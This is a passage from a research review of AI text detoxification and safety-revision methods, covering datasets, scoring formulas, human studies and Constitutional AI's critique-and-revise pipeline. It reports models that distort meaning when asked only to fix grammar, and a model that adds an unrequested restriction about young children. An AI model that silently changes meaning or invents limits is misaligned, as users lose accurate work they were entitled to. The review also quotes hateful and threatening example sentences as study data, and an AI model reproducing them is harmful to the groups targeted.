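In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) built the first dataset of toxic sentences paired with non-toxic versions. They took 21,000 English sentences in equal parts from Reddit, Twitter and a collection of online comments released by Jigsaw. Each sentence went to three crowd workers, who tried to rewrite it so that it no longer sounded offensive but still meant the same. Other workers then checked whether the rewrite kept the meaning and whether any insults or swearing remained. A worker was paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks.

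The instructions didn't specify how large an edit should be, but most workers made small ones, averaging 1.36 changes per sentence, where one change could cover several neighboring words. For example, "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" became "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty." A few workers overcorrected by replacing neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms.

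Workers could also press a button labeled "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason, such as that removing the offense would change the meaning. Of the 21,000 sentences, 12,610 had at least one accepted rewrite. The others made no sense, weren't toxic, couldn't be made nontoxic without changing their meaning, or had no rewrite that passed the checks. Jigsaw comments were the hardest to rewrite, with accepted rewrites for only 44 percent, compared with 71 percent for Reddit. Removing or replacing a common swear word made up only 3 percent of the changes to Jigsaw comments, compared with more than a fifth of the changes to Reddit and Twitter sentences.

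One of the rejected sentences was "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives." Like the advice about mothers and shift work, it contains no rude word to delete, and any harmless version would have to make a different claim. Leaving it out makes sense in a dataset of paraphrases, but a system trained or tested on the remaining sentences is rarely exposed to harmful claims in polite words.

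Later datasets are selective in similar ways. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) keeps the option to skip a sentence and accepts only sentences in which fewer than half the words are toxic keywords. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) limits toxicity to vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hatred toward groups. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) uses language models instead of crowd workers to rewrite sentences, but it first discards every sentence in which an automatic detector finds no specific stretch of toxic words.

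*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes how collaborators chose test sentences for a competition in 15 languages. For French, a language model first removed sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify, including about half of the highly toxic sentences but only 22 percent of the moderately toxic ones. The Hebrew team kept only explicitly offensive comments. The Japanese annotator reviewed 3,488 sentences to produce 600 rewrites, mostly because the rest were toxic throughout.

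A developer correcting a model's unsafe answers can't skip the difficult ones with a "can't rewrite" button; the closest option is to replace them. Detoxification results therefore provide little evidence about the drafts for which a developer would most need to choose between a deep edit and a refusal.

### Scoring a rewrite

Logacheva and colleagues scored detoxification systems with a joint score, which multiplies three measures for each sentence and averages the products:

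$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{STA}(y_i)\cdot\mathrm{SIM}(x_i,y_i)\cdot\mathrm{FL}(y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a toxic sentence and $y_i$ its rewrite. Style accuracy (STA) is 1 if a toxicity classifier rates the rewrite as non-toxic and 0 otherwise. SIM is the cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. FL is 1 if another classifier accepts the rewrite as fluent and 0 otherwise. Because the metric multiplies these measures, a rewrite that the classifier still rates as toxic scores 0, however faithful it is. Copying every input unchanged scored 0.02.

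To check the automatic scores, six language researchers judged 200 test sentences by hand. The next table compares their judgments with those scores for four systems. The simplest system deletes any swear word that appears on a list. CondBERT replaces toxic words with words that a language model suggests in their place. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence while a second model steers it away from toxic wording. BART is a small language model that Logacheva and colleagues trained on the crowd workers' rewrites.

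| System | Automatic similarity | Automatic joint score | Judged non-toxic | Judged to keep the meaning | Judged good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 0.93 | 0.46 | 78.5% | 44.5% | 21% |
| CondBERT | 0.77 | 0.62 | 93.5% | 25.0% | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 0.62 | 93.0% | 41.5% | 37% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 0.68 | 83.0% | 92.5% | 76% |

Deleting toxic words gives the highest automatic score for similarity to the original, but people judged that it lost the meaning more than half the time. For example, it turned "your types of examples are idiotic" into "your types of examples are". CondBERT, which also edits locally, changed "idiotic" to "very interesting", so a small edit can still reverse what a sentence says. Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between the automatic joint score and the human joint score.

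The human columns also show the two failures that Park later named residual harm and over-modification. BART, trained on mostly small edits, kept the meaning best, but 17 percent of its outputs were still toxic. CondBERT and ParaGeDi left only about 7 percent toxic but usually distorted the meaning. A single combined score doesn't show which of these failures a system is prone to.

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with native speakers' ratings of 20 systems in nine languages. In every language, both of their new combined scores agreed with the ratings more than a later version of the joint score, which measures fluency by overlap with a human rewrite. For meaning alone, similarity to the toxic original matched the ratings best in five of the nine languages, although they had expected similarity to a human rewrite to be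 a better guide. They suspect that raters favor outputs that stay close to the source and mark down good paraphrases. If so, even human ratings of meaning are biased toward small edits.

The 2025 competition used a revised joint score that compares each output with both the toxic source and a human rewrite. An output gets zero for toxicity only if the classifier rates it as more toxic than the source, so an unchanged copy does not get zero. In the nine languages with training data, human rewrites averaged 0.854 and the best system 0.685. Deleting listed words scored 0.536, and copying the toxic text scored 0.475, more than two-thirds of the best system's score.

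*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes from these results that automatic methods are still far from the human baseline. That is true of Tatar, the language it studies, but in other languages the gap depends on the scoring. The revised score favored the human rewrites because it compared them with themselves. When Dementieva and colleagues had a fine-tuned language model judge the outputs instead, human rewrites averaged 0.822 and the best system 0.812, and in English the best systems scored higher than people.

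### Local edits against free rewrites

Park's study, from July 2026, compares local and free editing. Its 60 English inputs are 30 hand-picked sentences and 30 posts from HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote each input twice. For the free rewrite, the model was instructed to write a respectful version that kept the original meaning as far as possible. For the local edit, the prompt also listed the harmful spans and limited the rewrite to them.

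All 31 annotators compared all 60 pairs without knowing which method produced each output, giving 1,860 judgments. They chose the output they found more appropriate as a detoxified version, or said there was no clear difference, and gave one main reason. A method won an input if it received more votes than the other method and more than "no clear difference". Park had also sorted the inputs into a "strong" and a "mild" group of 30 each.

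| Group | Free rewrite won | Local edit won | Neither won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Mild | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| All inputs | 39 | 15 | 6 |

The two methods were about even in the strong group, but free rewriting was preferred in nearly every case in the mild group. A difference this large would be very unlikely if preference did not depend on the group (p = 0.00013).

People who chose the free rewrite mostly cared about harm. In 36 percent of their 981 judgments, they said the local edit had not removed enough of it, and in 29 percent they said the free rewrite reduced toxicity more effectively. People chose the local edit in 600 judgments. In 42 percent of these, they said the free rewrite changed too much, and in 27 percent they said the local edit kept the meaning better.

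In Park's example of residual harm, the input is "You're a fucking waste of space." The local edit deletes the swear word, leaving "You're a waste of space." The free version is "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." The free version was preferred by 25 annotators and the local edit by 4.

Over-modification shows up in the rewrites of "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." The free rewrite drops the accusation, suggests a misunderstanding and proposes clearing it up. The local edit, "You're not being entirely honest, and some might have concerns about your authenticity", is much softer but still an accusation. The local edit won by 23 votes to 8. It keeps hardly any of the original words, so an instruction to edit locally doesn't guarantee a small edit.

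A third input was "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak." The local edit changed "dumb" to "thoughtful", which turns the criticism into praise and makes the rest of the sentence absurd. The free rewrite, "Next time, consider your words more carefully", won by 26 votes to 4.

Park warns against concluding that severe texts need local edits and mild ones need rewrites. Nobody validated the two groups. HateXplain posts labeled as hate speech went into the strong group and those labeled as merely offensive into the mild group, while Park assigned the other 30 inputs by hand. Only one model wrote the outputs, so another might produce different results. The two prompts also differ in more than the list of harmful spans, because only one tells the model to leave the rest of the sentence alone, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of marking spans. Having 31 annotators makes the verdict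 on each input more reliable, but there are only 60 inputs.

The local prompt also had the advantage of receiving spans that people had marked. A working system would have to find the spans itself and would miss some of them. Because the annotators only chose the better output of each pair, a winning rewrite may still be harmful. "You don't seem to be contributing much right now" is still a put-down, though a milder one.

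The preference for free rewriting may be even stronger than 39 to 15 when the text being corrected is a model's own answer. More than two-thirds of the judgments for local edits were based on avoiding unnecessary change or keeping the meaning. Those reasons seem weaker for a model's draft, which has no speaker whose hostile stance must be preserved, while the complaint that local edits leave harm behind still applies in full. However, free rewriting could lose a great deal of useful content from a long answer, a larger loss than Park's inputs can show, since a one-line insult contains almost none.

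### What a weighted score rewards

Many detoxification studies add toxicity reduction and similarity together with a weight, instead of multiplying them. If $\Delta T$ is the fall in the toxicity score, $S$ the similarity to the original and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1, the score is

$$Q=w\,\Delta T+(1-w)\,S.$$

Park computed both parts for the 30 HateXplain inputs, using Perspective API for toxicity and BERTScore for similarity. Local edits averaged 0.911 for similarity and 0.424 for toxicity reduction, and free rewrites averaged 0.862 and 0.527. Free rewriting therefore gains 0.103 on toxicity and loses 0.049 on similarity, so it has the higher average score when

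$$0.103\,w>0.049\,(1-w),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad w>\frac{0.049}{0.152}\approx 0.32.$$

The results for individual inputs change at about the same point. Local edits score higher on 21 of the 30 inputs at a weight of 0.2, on 13 at 0.4 and on 9 at 0.6. Someone could therefore use the same outputs to report that local editing works better or worse, depending on whether they set the weight at 0.2 or 0.6.

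A very low weight is also a problem because an unchanged copy of the toxic text then outscores the average local edit. The copy has a similarity of 1 and a toxicity reduction of 0, so it scores $1-w$, which is the higher score when $w$ is below about 0.17. On these averages, local editing is the best of the three options only when $w$ is between 0.17 and 0.32.

Even that range depends on how BERTScore is scaled. Rescaling Park's raw scores as described earlier, with a baseline $b$ of 0.8 chosen for illustration, widens the similarity gap from 0.049 to 0.245 and moves the range to 0.51–0.70. So a weight has no meaning until someone decides how much similarity to give up for a given fall in toxicity.

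Park also ran both prompts on 300 HateXplain posts with five models. At a weight of 0.6, free rewriting scored higher on 63 to 79 percent of the posts, depending on the model. Across the five models, the closer the local edits stayed to the original, the less they reduced toxicity. Qwen3-8B stayed closest, with a similarity of 0.954 and a toxicity reduction of 0.229, while Mistral 7B changed the text most, with a similarity of 0.879 and a reduction of 0.468.

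Language models used as judges did not reproduce the human pattern either. Park gave the 60 pairs to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which preferred the free rewrite for 42 and 46 inputs. That matches people's overall preference, but neither model showed any real difference between the strong and mild groups. When both people and GPT-4o picked a winner, they agreed 67 percent of the time, which is hardly better than chance would produce, because both picked free rewriting so often. A developer who relied on such a judge would miss most of the cases where people preferred the local edit.

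### Training a detoxifier on the score

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained language models to do well on both toxicity and similarity. They first fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 ParaDetox pairs, after removing pairs whose two sentences differed too much in meaning. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more probable. For each toxic sentence $s$, the model wrote four rewrites, and each rewrite $o$ received the reward

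$$R(s,o)=\lambda\cdot\mathrm{NonToxic}(o)+\mathrm{Sim}(s,o),$$

where NonToxic is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is harmless. Training favored rewrites with a higher reward than the average of the four. This stage needed no human rewrites, only toxic sentences.

The best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reached a joint score of 69.6 out of 100 on the ParaDetox test set, compared with 65.4 for the human rewrites. Almost all of this lead comes from similarity to the original text, where the model scored 82.4 and people scored 77.3. Their scores were nearly equal on non-toxicity, at 96.0 and 95.5 percent, and on fluency. By these measures, the model's rewrites were about as safe as the human ones but closer to the toxic originals. That is a real improvement on test sentences where a small edit is enough, but the same reward would favor keeping a claim that is itself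 harmful.

Yu and colleagues say that their system handles implicit toxicity poorly. They blame the training data, which contain few examples of it, and add that even human annotators sometimes fail to recognize it. Their results with different reward weights suggest another cause. Raising the weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic outputs from 92.9 to 96.0 percent, but at a weight of 7 the share fell to 95.2 percent. They explain the drop by saying that the classifier used for the reward misses some subtle toxicity that the stricter test classifier catches. A larger weight can't fix this, because training never penalizes harm that the reward classifier fails to detect.

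### Training a model on detoxified text

The studies so far evaluate the rewritten text, but for safety training, what a model learns from that text matters more. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote toxic texts, trained models on the rewritten versions and measured how toxic those models were afterwards.

The source texts were hateful statements about social groups. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters rewrote each one. At every step, the method lowered the scores of words that a smaller model, trained on the toxic originals, favored more than the rewriting model did. It produced 18 candidates per text and kept the one with the highest equally weighted sum of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

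Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older language model from OpenAI, on 640 of the rewritten texts. They gave it prompts containing explicit or implicit toxicity and sampled 25 continuations of each. Fine-tuning cut the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best earlier method they tested reached 0.42. For prompts about disability, which the training texts did not cover, the chance fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Newer models also improved. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance fell from 0.55 to 0.20.

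A smaller experiment with GPT2-XL shows how little closeness to the original reveals about the effect on the trained model:

| How the training texts were rewritten | Similarity to the originals | Chance of a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.54 |
| Prompt only | 0.845 | 0.48 |
| Prompt only, best of three candidates | 0.866 | 0.48 |
| Prompt and suppression of toxic words | 0.847 | 0.26 |
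| The same, best of three candidates | 0.869 | 0.28 |

Suppressing toxic words nearly halved the trained model's toxicity, although the rewrites were as similar to the originals as those from the prompt alone. The result depended on which words changed, which the similarity score does not measure. The advantage was smaller for other models. With Llama 2 7B, prompted rewrites alone reduced the chance of toxic output from 0.59 to 0.25, and the full method reduced it to 0.16.

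The training had drawbacks. The variety of GPT2-XL's output fell by about half on one measure, and the share of continuations with ten tokens or fewer doubled to 9 percent. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test fell by three percentage points. Shao and colleagues did not train a model on 640 ordinary harmless texts for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from training on any calm writing rather than on careful rewrites of toxic texts.

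A bigger concern is that Shao and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to score the trained models. If Detoxify fails to detect a kind of harm, that harm can stay in the training texts and go uncounted in the results. Their published examples suggest this happens. A sentence that used a slur to say that Jews are in charge became "the Jews have taken control", which is the same conspiracy theory without the slur. A threat to stab a Muslim family became "Every time I see your family, I just want to intervene harshly." An outburst against foreigners became a statement that they "just don't bother me", the opposite of what the writer meant.

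The trained models' output has the same weakness. One test prompt claims that women who sleep with trans women are gay and should admit it. After training, Llama 2 7B continued it with "that's how I see it", which is polite but agrees with the claim.

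## What does a small edit leave when the harm lies in the claim or the framing?

Whether a small edit is enough depends on where the harm lies. Deleting an insult leaves the rest of a text's meaning in place, including any false claim, hidden assumption or bad advice. That meaning may also include framing, which is what a text suggests without stating it, through emphasis, presupposition, word choice or omission.

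### Where harm can sit in a text

| Where the harm lies | Example from hiring advice | Can deleting or swapping words remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "Those silly girls" | Yes |
| A claim | "Mothers are unreliable workers." | Only if the new words change what the sentence asserts |
| A presupposition | "Find out early which mothers will let you down." | Sometimes, if a single word introduces it |
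| An act, such as a threat or advice | "Ask mothers about childcare first." | Not by softening the tone; the advice itself has to change |
| Emphasis | Five true drawbacks of hiring parents, then one benefit | Rarely; the reviser has to reorder, cut or add material |
| An omission | Interview tips with nothing about discrimination law | No; the reviser has to add text |

A presupposition is something a sentence treats as already agreed. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that particular words and constructions, called triggers, introduce presuppositions. In the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician", an example from *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019), the trigger is "exposed", because people can only expose what is true. Changing that one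 word to "described" is enough to turn the accusation back into somebody's opinion. A one-word edit can't repair "Find out early which mothers will let you down", because the advice has no purpose without the assumption that some of them will.

Milder wording also leaves a threat or demand intact. In an example from *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), a detoxification system replaced a crude word in a coercive sexual demand but kept the demand. Harm from emphasis or omission is even harder to find. Every sentence of a one-sided answer can be accurate and polite, so a reviser who checks one sentence at a time may see nothing to correct.

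### A polite version of the hiring advice

The draft from the first section read "Those silly girls with small kids always call in sick, so ask them about childcare first." A more courteous reviser might write:

> Mothers of young children may need more sick days, so ask them about childcare first.

The edit removes the insult, changes "always" to "may", and describes a need instead of blaming anyone. The remaining claim is cautious enough that it could be true on average, and a fact-checker might let it pass. But the sentence still uses a generalization about mothers as a reason to treat each of them differently. Its last six words are unchanged, so the owner will still question only mothers.

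A small edit also leaves the unstated assumptions in place. The advice makes sense only if looking after a sick child falls to the mother, and if an applicant's childcare is the employer's business. If a reviser deleted the claim about sick days, "Ask mothers about childcare first" would still depend on both assumptions. Changing "Mothers" to "Parents" would fix only the assumption about women, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's warning about childcare questions would still apply.

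The polite version is 10 operations from the draft by the word count used earlier, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.29. The claim-level edit, which has the owner ask everyone about availability, is 13 operations away, with an overlap of 0.20. The polite version changes nearly as much text but fixes far less. A developer who capped corrections at 12 operations would accept it and reject the edit that repairs the advice.

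### Neutral wording on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has a long record of small edits to slanted text. Under its neutral point of view policy, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer nonjudgmental language. Pryzant and colleagues collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 that editors had justified by this policy, and extracted about 181,000 before-and-after sentence pairs from them.

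They sorted a sample of 500 pairs by hand. In 58 percent, the problem was what they call framing bias, in the narrow sense of loaded words, such as "pilfered from" where "based on" would do. Another 25 percent had epistemological bias, wording that makes a claim seem more or less believable, often through a presupposition. Demographic bias, or assumptions about groups of people, accounted for 12 percent, and the rest were noise.

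One demographic example began "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity." The editor made the sentence plural, changing "his career" to "their careers". This small edit works because the assumption that programmers are men is incidental to the sentence, whereas the assumption about mothers is the reason for the hiring advice.

Like the detoxification datasets, the collection favors problems that small edits can solve. Pryzant and colleagues discarded revisions that changed more than one sentence or more than half the words. They trained and tested their systems only on pairs where the editor had changed or deleted a single word, and they describe these as probably among the simplest cases. Their more accurate system reproduced the editor's exact change in 46 percent of test sentences.

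In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, a much more capable general-purpose model, 200 biased sentences from the same collection, along with Wikipedia's policy. In some runs they had the model criticize the sentence before revising it, and in some they told it to change only what was necessary. The table scores the words GPT-4 removed against those Wikipedia's editors removed.

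| Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Revise, changing only what is necessary | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Criticize, then revise | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Criticize, then revise, changing only what is necessary | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Across all four prompts, GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that editors had removed (recall), and 37 percent of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed (precision). Not counting changes to common words such as "the", GPT-4 made about 14 changes per sentence and the editors made about 4. The editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it deleted. Asking for restraint raised precision and lowered recall, as it did in grammar correction.

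Some of the extra changes made the text worse. An editor had deleted "noted" before a photographer's name, but one of GPT-4's revisions called the photographer "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral. Other changes improved on the editor's work. An article said that an herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. The Wikipedia editor wrote "treats", which is more confident, and GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". As in grammar correction, the precision score counts such alternatives as mistakes.

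When 147 crowd workers compared the revisions without knowing who had written them, they judged GPT-4's to be more neutral about 70 percent of the time. They also found GPT-4's sentences more fluent, which may have influenced their judgment of neutrality.

### Slant that survives a change of wording

Both Wikipedia studies deal with wording inside a sentence. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) examines slant across whole articles, using coverage of 100 news events by three US outlets with different politics. Annotators marked 1,727 biased passages. Of these, 28 percent were lexical bias, which a reviser can reduce by replacing or removing loaded words. The other 72 percent were informational bias, meaning facts, speculation or background that sway the reader's opinion of someone.

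For example, a Fox News report on Democrats who wanted an investigator's findings released mentioned that several candidates were also collecting supporters' email addresses. The detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods, but in this report it suggests opportunism, and a reviser can't fix that by swapping words. Nearly half of the informational bias was in quotations, which a reviser can't reword without misquoting someone.

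Current tools often treat such slant as a language problem. The *UnBias-Plus* toolkit (2026) finds and rewrites biased passages. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) uses language models to score and revise news paragraphs. It acknowledges that the bias may come from the choice of what to cover, but still treats it as biased language.

Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, measured how much slant such rewriting removes. A language model slanted 60 news articles while keeping the facts, using recorded changes that inserted loaded words, changed who appeared as the subject of a sentence, or moved information earlier or later. Three other models then described the framing of the slanted articles and rewrote them to be as free of framing as possible. Their rewrites kept the facts fairly well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but reversed only 4 to 7 percent of the recorded changes. They reversed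 1 to 4 percent of the changes in the order of information.

Recognizing the slant hardly helped the models correct it. When a model had correctly named the slant's type and direction, its rewrite still reversed only 7 percent of the changes. These figures probably understate what the models achieved, because the models never saw the original article, and a rewrite can be balanced without restoring the original order. Still, Liu had not limited the models to small edits, so more freedom to revise does not by itself solve the problem.

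In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had the language model o3-mini revise ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal outlet MSNBC. In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones, so "a license to discriminate" became "a permission to discriminate". The 176 conservative participants rated the revised headlines about as biased and as untrustworthy as the originals.

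In the second experiment, the model could rewrite whole sentences, and it softened the description of the policy to "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives rated the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale and 0.34 points less biased. These effects are modest. The two experiments also took place three months apart with different people, so comparing them is less reliable than a single randomized trial would be.

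The deeper edit also changed more of the content. Other conservatives compared each revision with its original and said factual claims had changed in 38 percent of judgments for the deeper edit and 24 percent for the word swaps.

Feroz and Kunst repeated the word-swap experiment with six language models in place of human readers. All six rated the revised headlines as less biased and more trustworthy, an effect the researchers had not found in people. A developer who uses a language model to grade safety revisions could likewise end up rewarding swaps that don't change the meaning.

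### Hate and harmful premises in polite words

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) describes implicit hate speech as indirect or coded language that uses irony, stereotypes or misinformation. Classifiers can be very poor at finding it. In *ParsHate* (2026), a study of hate speech in Persian, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model had an F1 score of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate and 2 to 5 on implicit hate. It did worst on cultural and historical references, which require outside knowledge to understand and made up nearly half of the implicit cases.

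A reviser who makes a hostile text more courteous may hide the harm from the classifier that checks the revision. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely heavily on words that name a group, and that positive words such as "brave" and "respect" can lead them to pass hateful text. Disguised insults are also harder for rewriting models to remove. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), the models detoxified sentences much less reliably when emoji or similar-sounding words concealed the insult.

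A model's answer can also accept a false or harmful premise in the user's question. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, asked models questions containing false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. Models that reason before answering did slightly better than others but still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the assumptions. Such an answer may contain no word that needs deleting, so the reviser has to add a sentence that corrects the premise.

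Under the safety rules in *Jagged Judges* (2026), an answer that reinforces a harmful premise is unsafe even if it gives no instructions. Real training data does not always meet this standard. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the Helpful and Harmless preference dataset, reproduces a pair of answers from a conversation about getting a homeless man sent to jail. The answer marked harmful suggests accusing him of a killing as well, while the one marked harmless asks, "Don't you have any homeless friends you can choose from?" Training on this pair teaches a model to prefer a milder answer that still goes along with the plan.

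### Dangerous information and missing information

Instructions for causing serious harm are dangerous because of what a reader can do with them, and their tone matters little. Adding a warning is a small edit that leaves every instruction in place, which *HarmThoughts* (2026) calls "performative safety". *Code Red!* (2025), which covers harmful programming requests, rejects the argument that a warning encourages responsible use, saying that it only shifts responsibility to users, who may ignore it. A model trained on the corrected answer would learn the instructions along with the warning.

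Deleting one detail may also achieve little. *WildSEEK* (2026) scores an answer as a failure if it brings someone with harmful aims measurably closer to their goal, even if the instructions are incomplete. When the deleted step is easy to find elsewhere, the remaining steps are almost as useful as before. A small edit can work if it removes a detail that is much harder to obtain than the rest, but recognizing that detail may take expert knowledge.

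*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a more thorough edit to produce less harmful versions of harmful drafts. Its prompt instructs a model to go through the whole reply, replacing specifics with general statements and instructions with descriptions. In one example, advice to make followers dependent by giving them food and shelter becomes a statement that cult leaders often provide "a sense of belonging and support". The edit keeps the topic and removes the method, but it also replaces nearly all of the draft's wording. The prompt still requires only that the reply be "meaningfully less harmful", which may fall short of safe.

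An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. In *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, all six models scored worse on omissions than on harmful advice. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful advice.

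A reviser who can only delete or swap words cannot repair an omission, and may create one by cutting useful advice along with the harmful parts. Adding the missing information still counts as a minimal edit if the standard requires it. But every inserted word increases the edit distance, so a developer who rewards closeness to the draft penalizes the insertions needed to fix an omission.

### Whose framing replaces the old one?

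People disagree about which framing is neutral, which is a reason to keep edits small. A reviser who removes one emphasis or wording must substitute another, which may add a slant the draft did not have. Park names this as a risk of free rewriting.

In Pryzant and colleagues' data, a Wikipedia editor changed a man's "exploitation" of leased labor to his "use" of it. When the researchers directed their system to the word "massacre", the system replaced it with "incident". Many readers would say that these one-word edits play down what happened.

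Reviewers, whether models or people, also differ in where they see bias. Half of the sentences that Ashkinaze and colleagues used to test detection were neutral, but ChatGPT 3.5, given no examples, labeled 83 percent of all the sentences as biased, while Mistral Medium labeled too few as biased. In Liu's study, Kimi-K2.6 reported a framing problem in 75 percent of the articles that nobody had deliberately slanted, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 17 percent. Fan and colleagues noticed that their human annotators sometimes marked a policy as negative bias because they disagreed with it, and had to discuss such cases to settle on a label.

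A reviser's instructions can also introduce a slant. Feroz and Kunst asked for "a conservative communication style", so readers may have been responding to a slant closer to their own. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o to write a caption with a positive tone for a photograph of trash and used syringes. The caption invited people to join "the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet" and did not mention the syringes.

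*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written and then revised in 2021 after expert feedback. Three language models revised the same first drafts with the same feedback. Measured by embeddings, the students' revisions shifted the meaning a little and in various directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for only minimal edits or grammar corrections.

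The size of the embedding shift doesn't show how far the arguments moved, because embeddings also reflect style and the models made the essays more formal. Individual examples show changes in meaning more clearly. One student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

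Changes like this are easy to miss in the finished text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) observes that rewriting by language models often leaves no clear trace. A developer who keeps the drafts can at least compare each one with its revision, claim by claim.

A consistent shift in framing matters more in training than in a single essay. Across thousands of corrections, accidental differences in framing would tend to cancel out, but a consistent shift would become part of what the model learns. Abdulhai and colleagues' results suggest that telling a reviser to make minimal edits won't reliably prevent this. It may work better to name the harm, let the reviser change whatever it affects, and tell the reviser to leave other framing alone. For example, under a rule against advice that treats applicants differently by sex, the reviser would have to change the hiring advice, whatever they think about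 working mothers, but would have no reason to replace "massacre" with "incident".

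## How much do critique-and-revise pipelines change an answer?

In the best-known examples of critique-and-revise pipelines, the revision discards almost the whole draft, even though the critique could limit the change to one bad sentence. Researchers who build these pipelines have done little to measure how much of the draft the revision keeps.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Their team at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 principles, which it called a constitution, and had a model apply them to its own drafts. The first stage of the method has five steps:

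1. **Draft.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. **Critique.** A program picks one of the principles at random and asks the model to criticize its answer, for example by identifying anything toxic, dangerous or illegal.
3. **Revision.** A matching request tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
4. **Repetition.** The revision becomes the new draft, and the program picks another principle. Each prompt goes through four rounds.
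5. **Fine-tuning.** A model learns to answer the original prompts with the revisions. It never sees the drafts or the critiques.

The team used 182,831 provocative prompts, most of them written by a model. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had not written the drafts, on the revisions from all four rounds and on ordinary answers to other prompts to keep it useful. In a second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, a model compares two new answers but does not revise them.

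In the paper's running example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. In the draft, the model agrees and names an app to use. The critique says that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The revision reverses the draft's answer by strongly advising against hacking and warning of legal trouble.

By the word count used earlier, the draft and the revision are 24 operations apart, out of a possible 25 for texts of their lengths. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.17. The longest phrase they share is "your neighbor's wifi", which comes from the user's question. A model could have written the revision without seeing the draft, so it is effectively a replacement.

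Little in that draft was worth keeping. Prompts designed to provoke harm often produce drafts like it, so they rarely test the harder case of a long, mostly sound answer with one bad passage. The revision request wouldn't encourage restraint in that case either, because it is an instruction to remove "any and all" harmful content and includes nothing about keeping the rest.

Most of the pipeline's small edits come after the harmful content is gone. In a longer example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model drafts six sentences of advice. In its first revision, the model drops all six, condemns theft and suggests food banks. In the second critique, it calls this answer "perfect", but the pipeline still asks for another revision. The model changes "against the law" to "illegal" and adds seven words about the cost of groceries, a word-level edit distance of 10 from a 37-word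 text. In the fourth critique, the model says that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and it removes that discussion in the fourth revision.

### More rounds, critiques and principles

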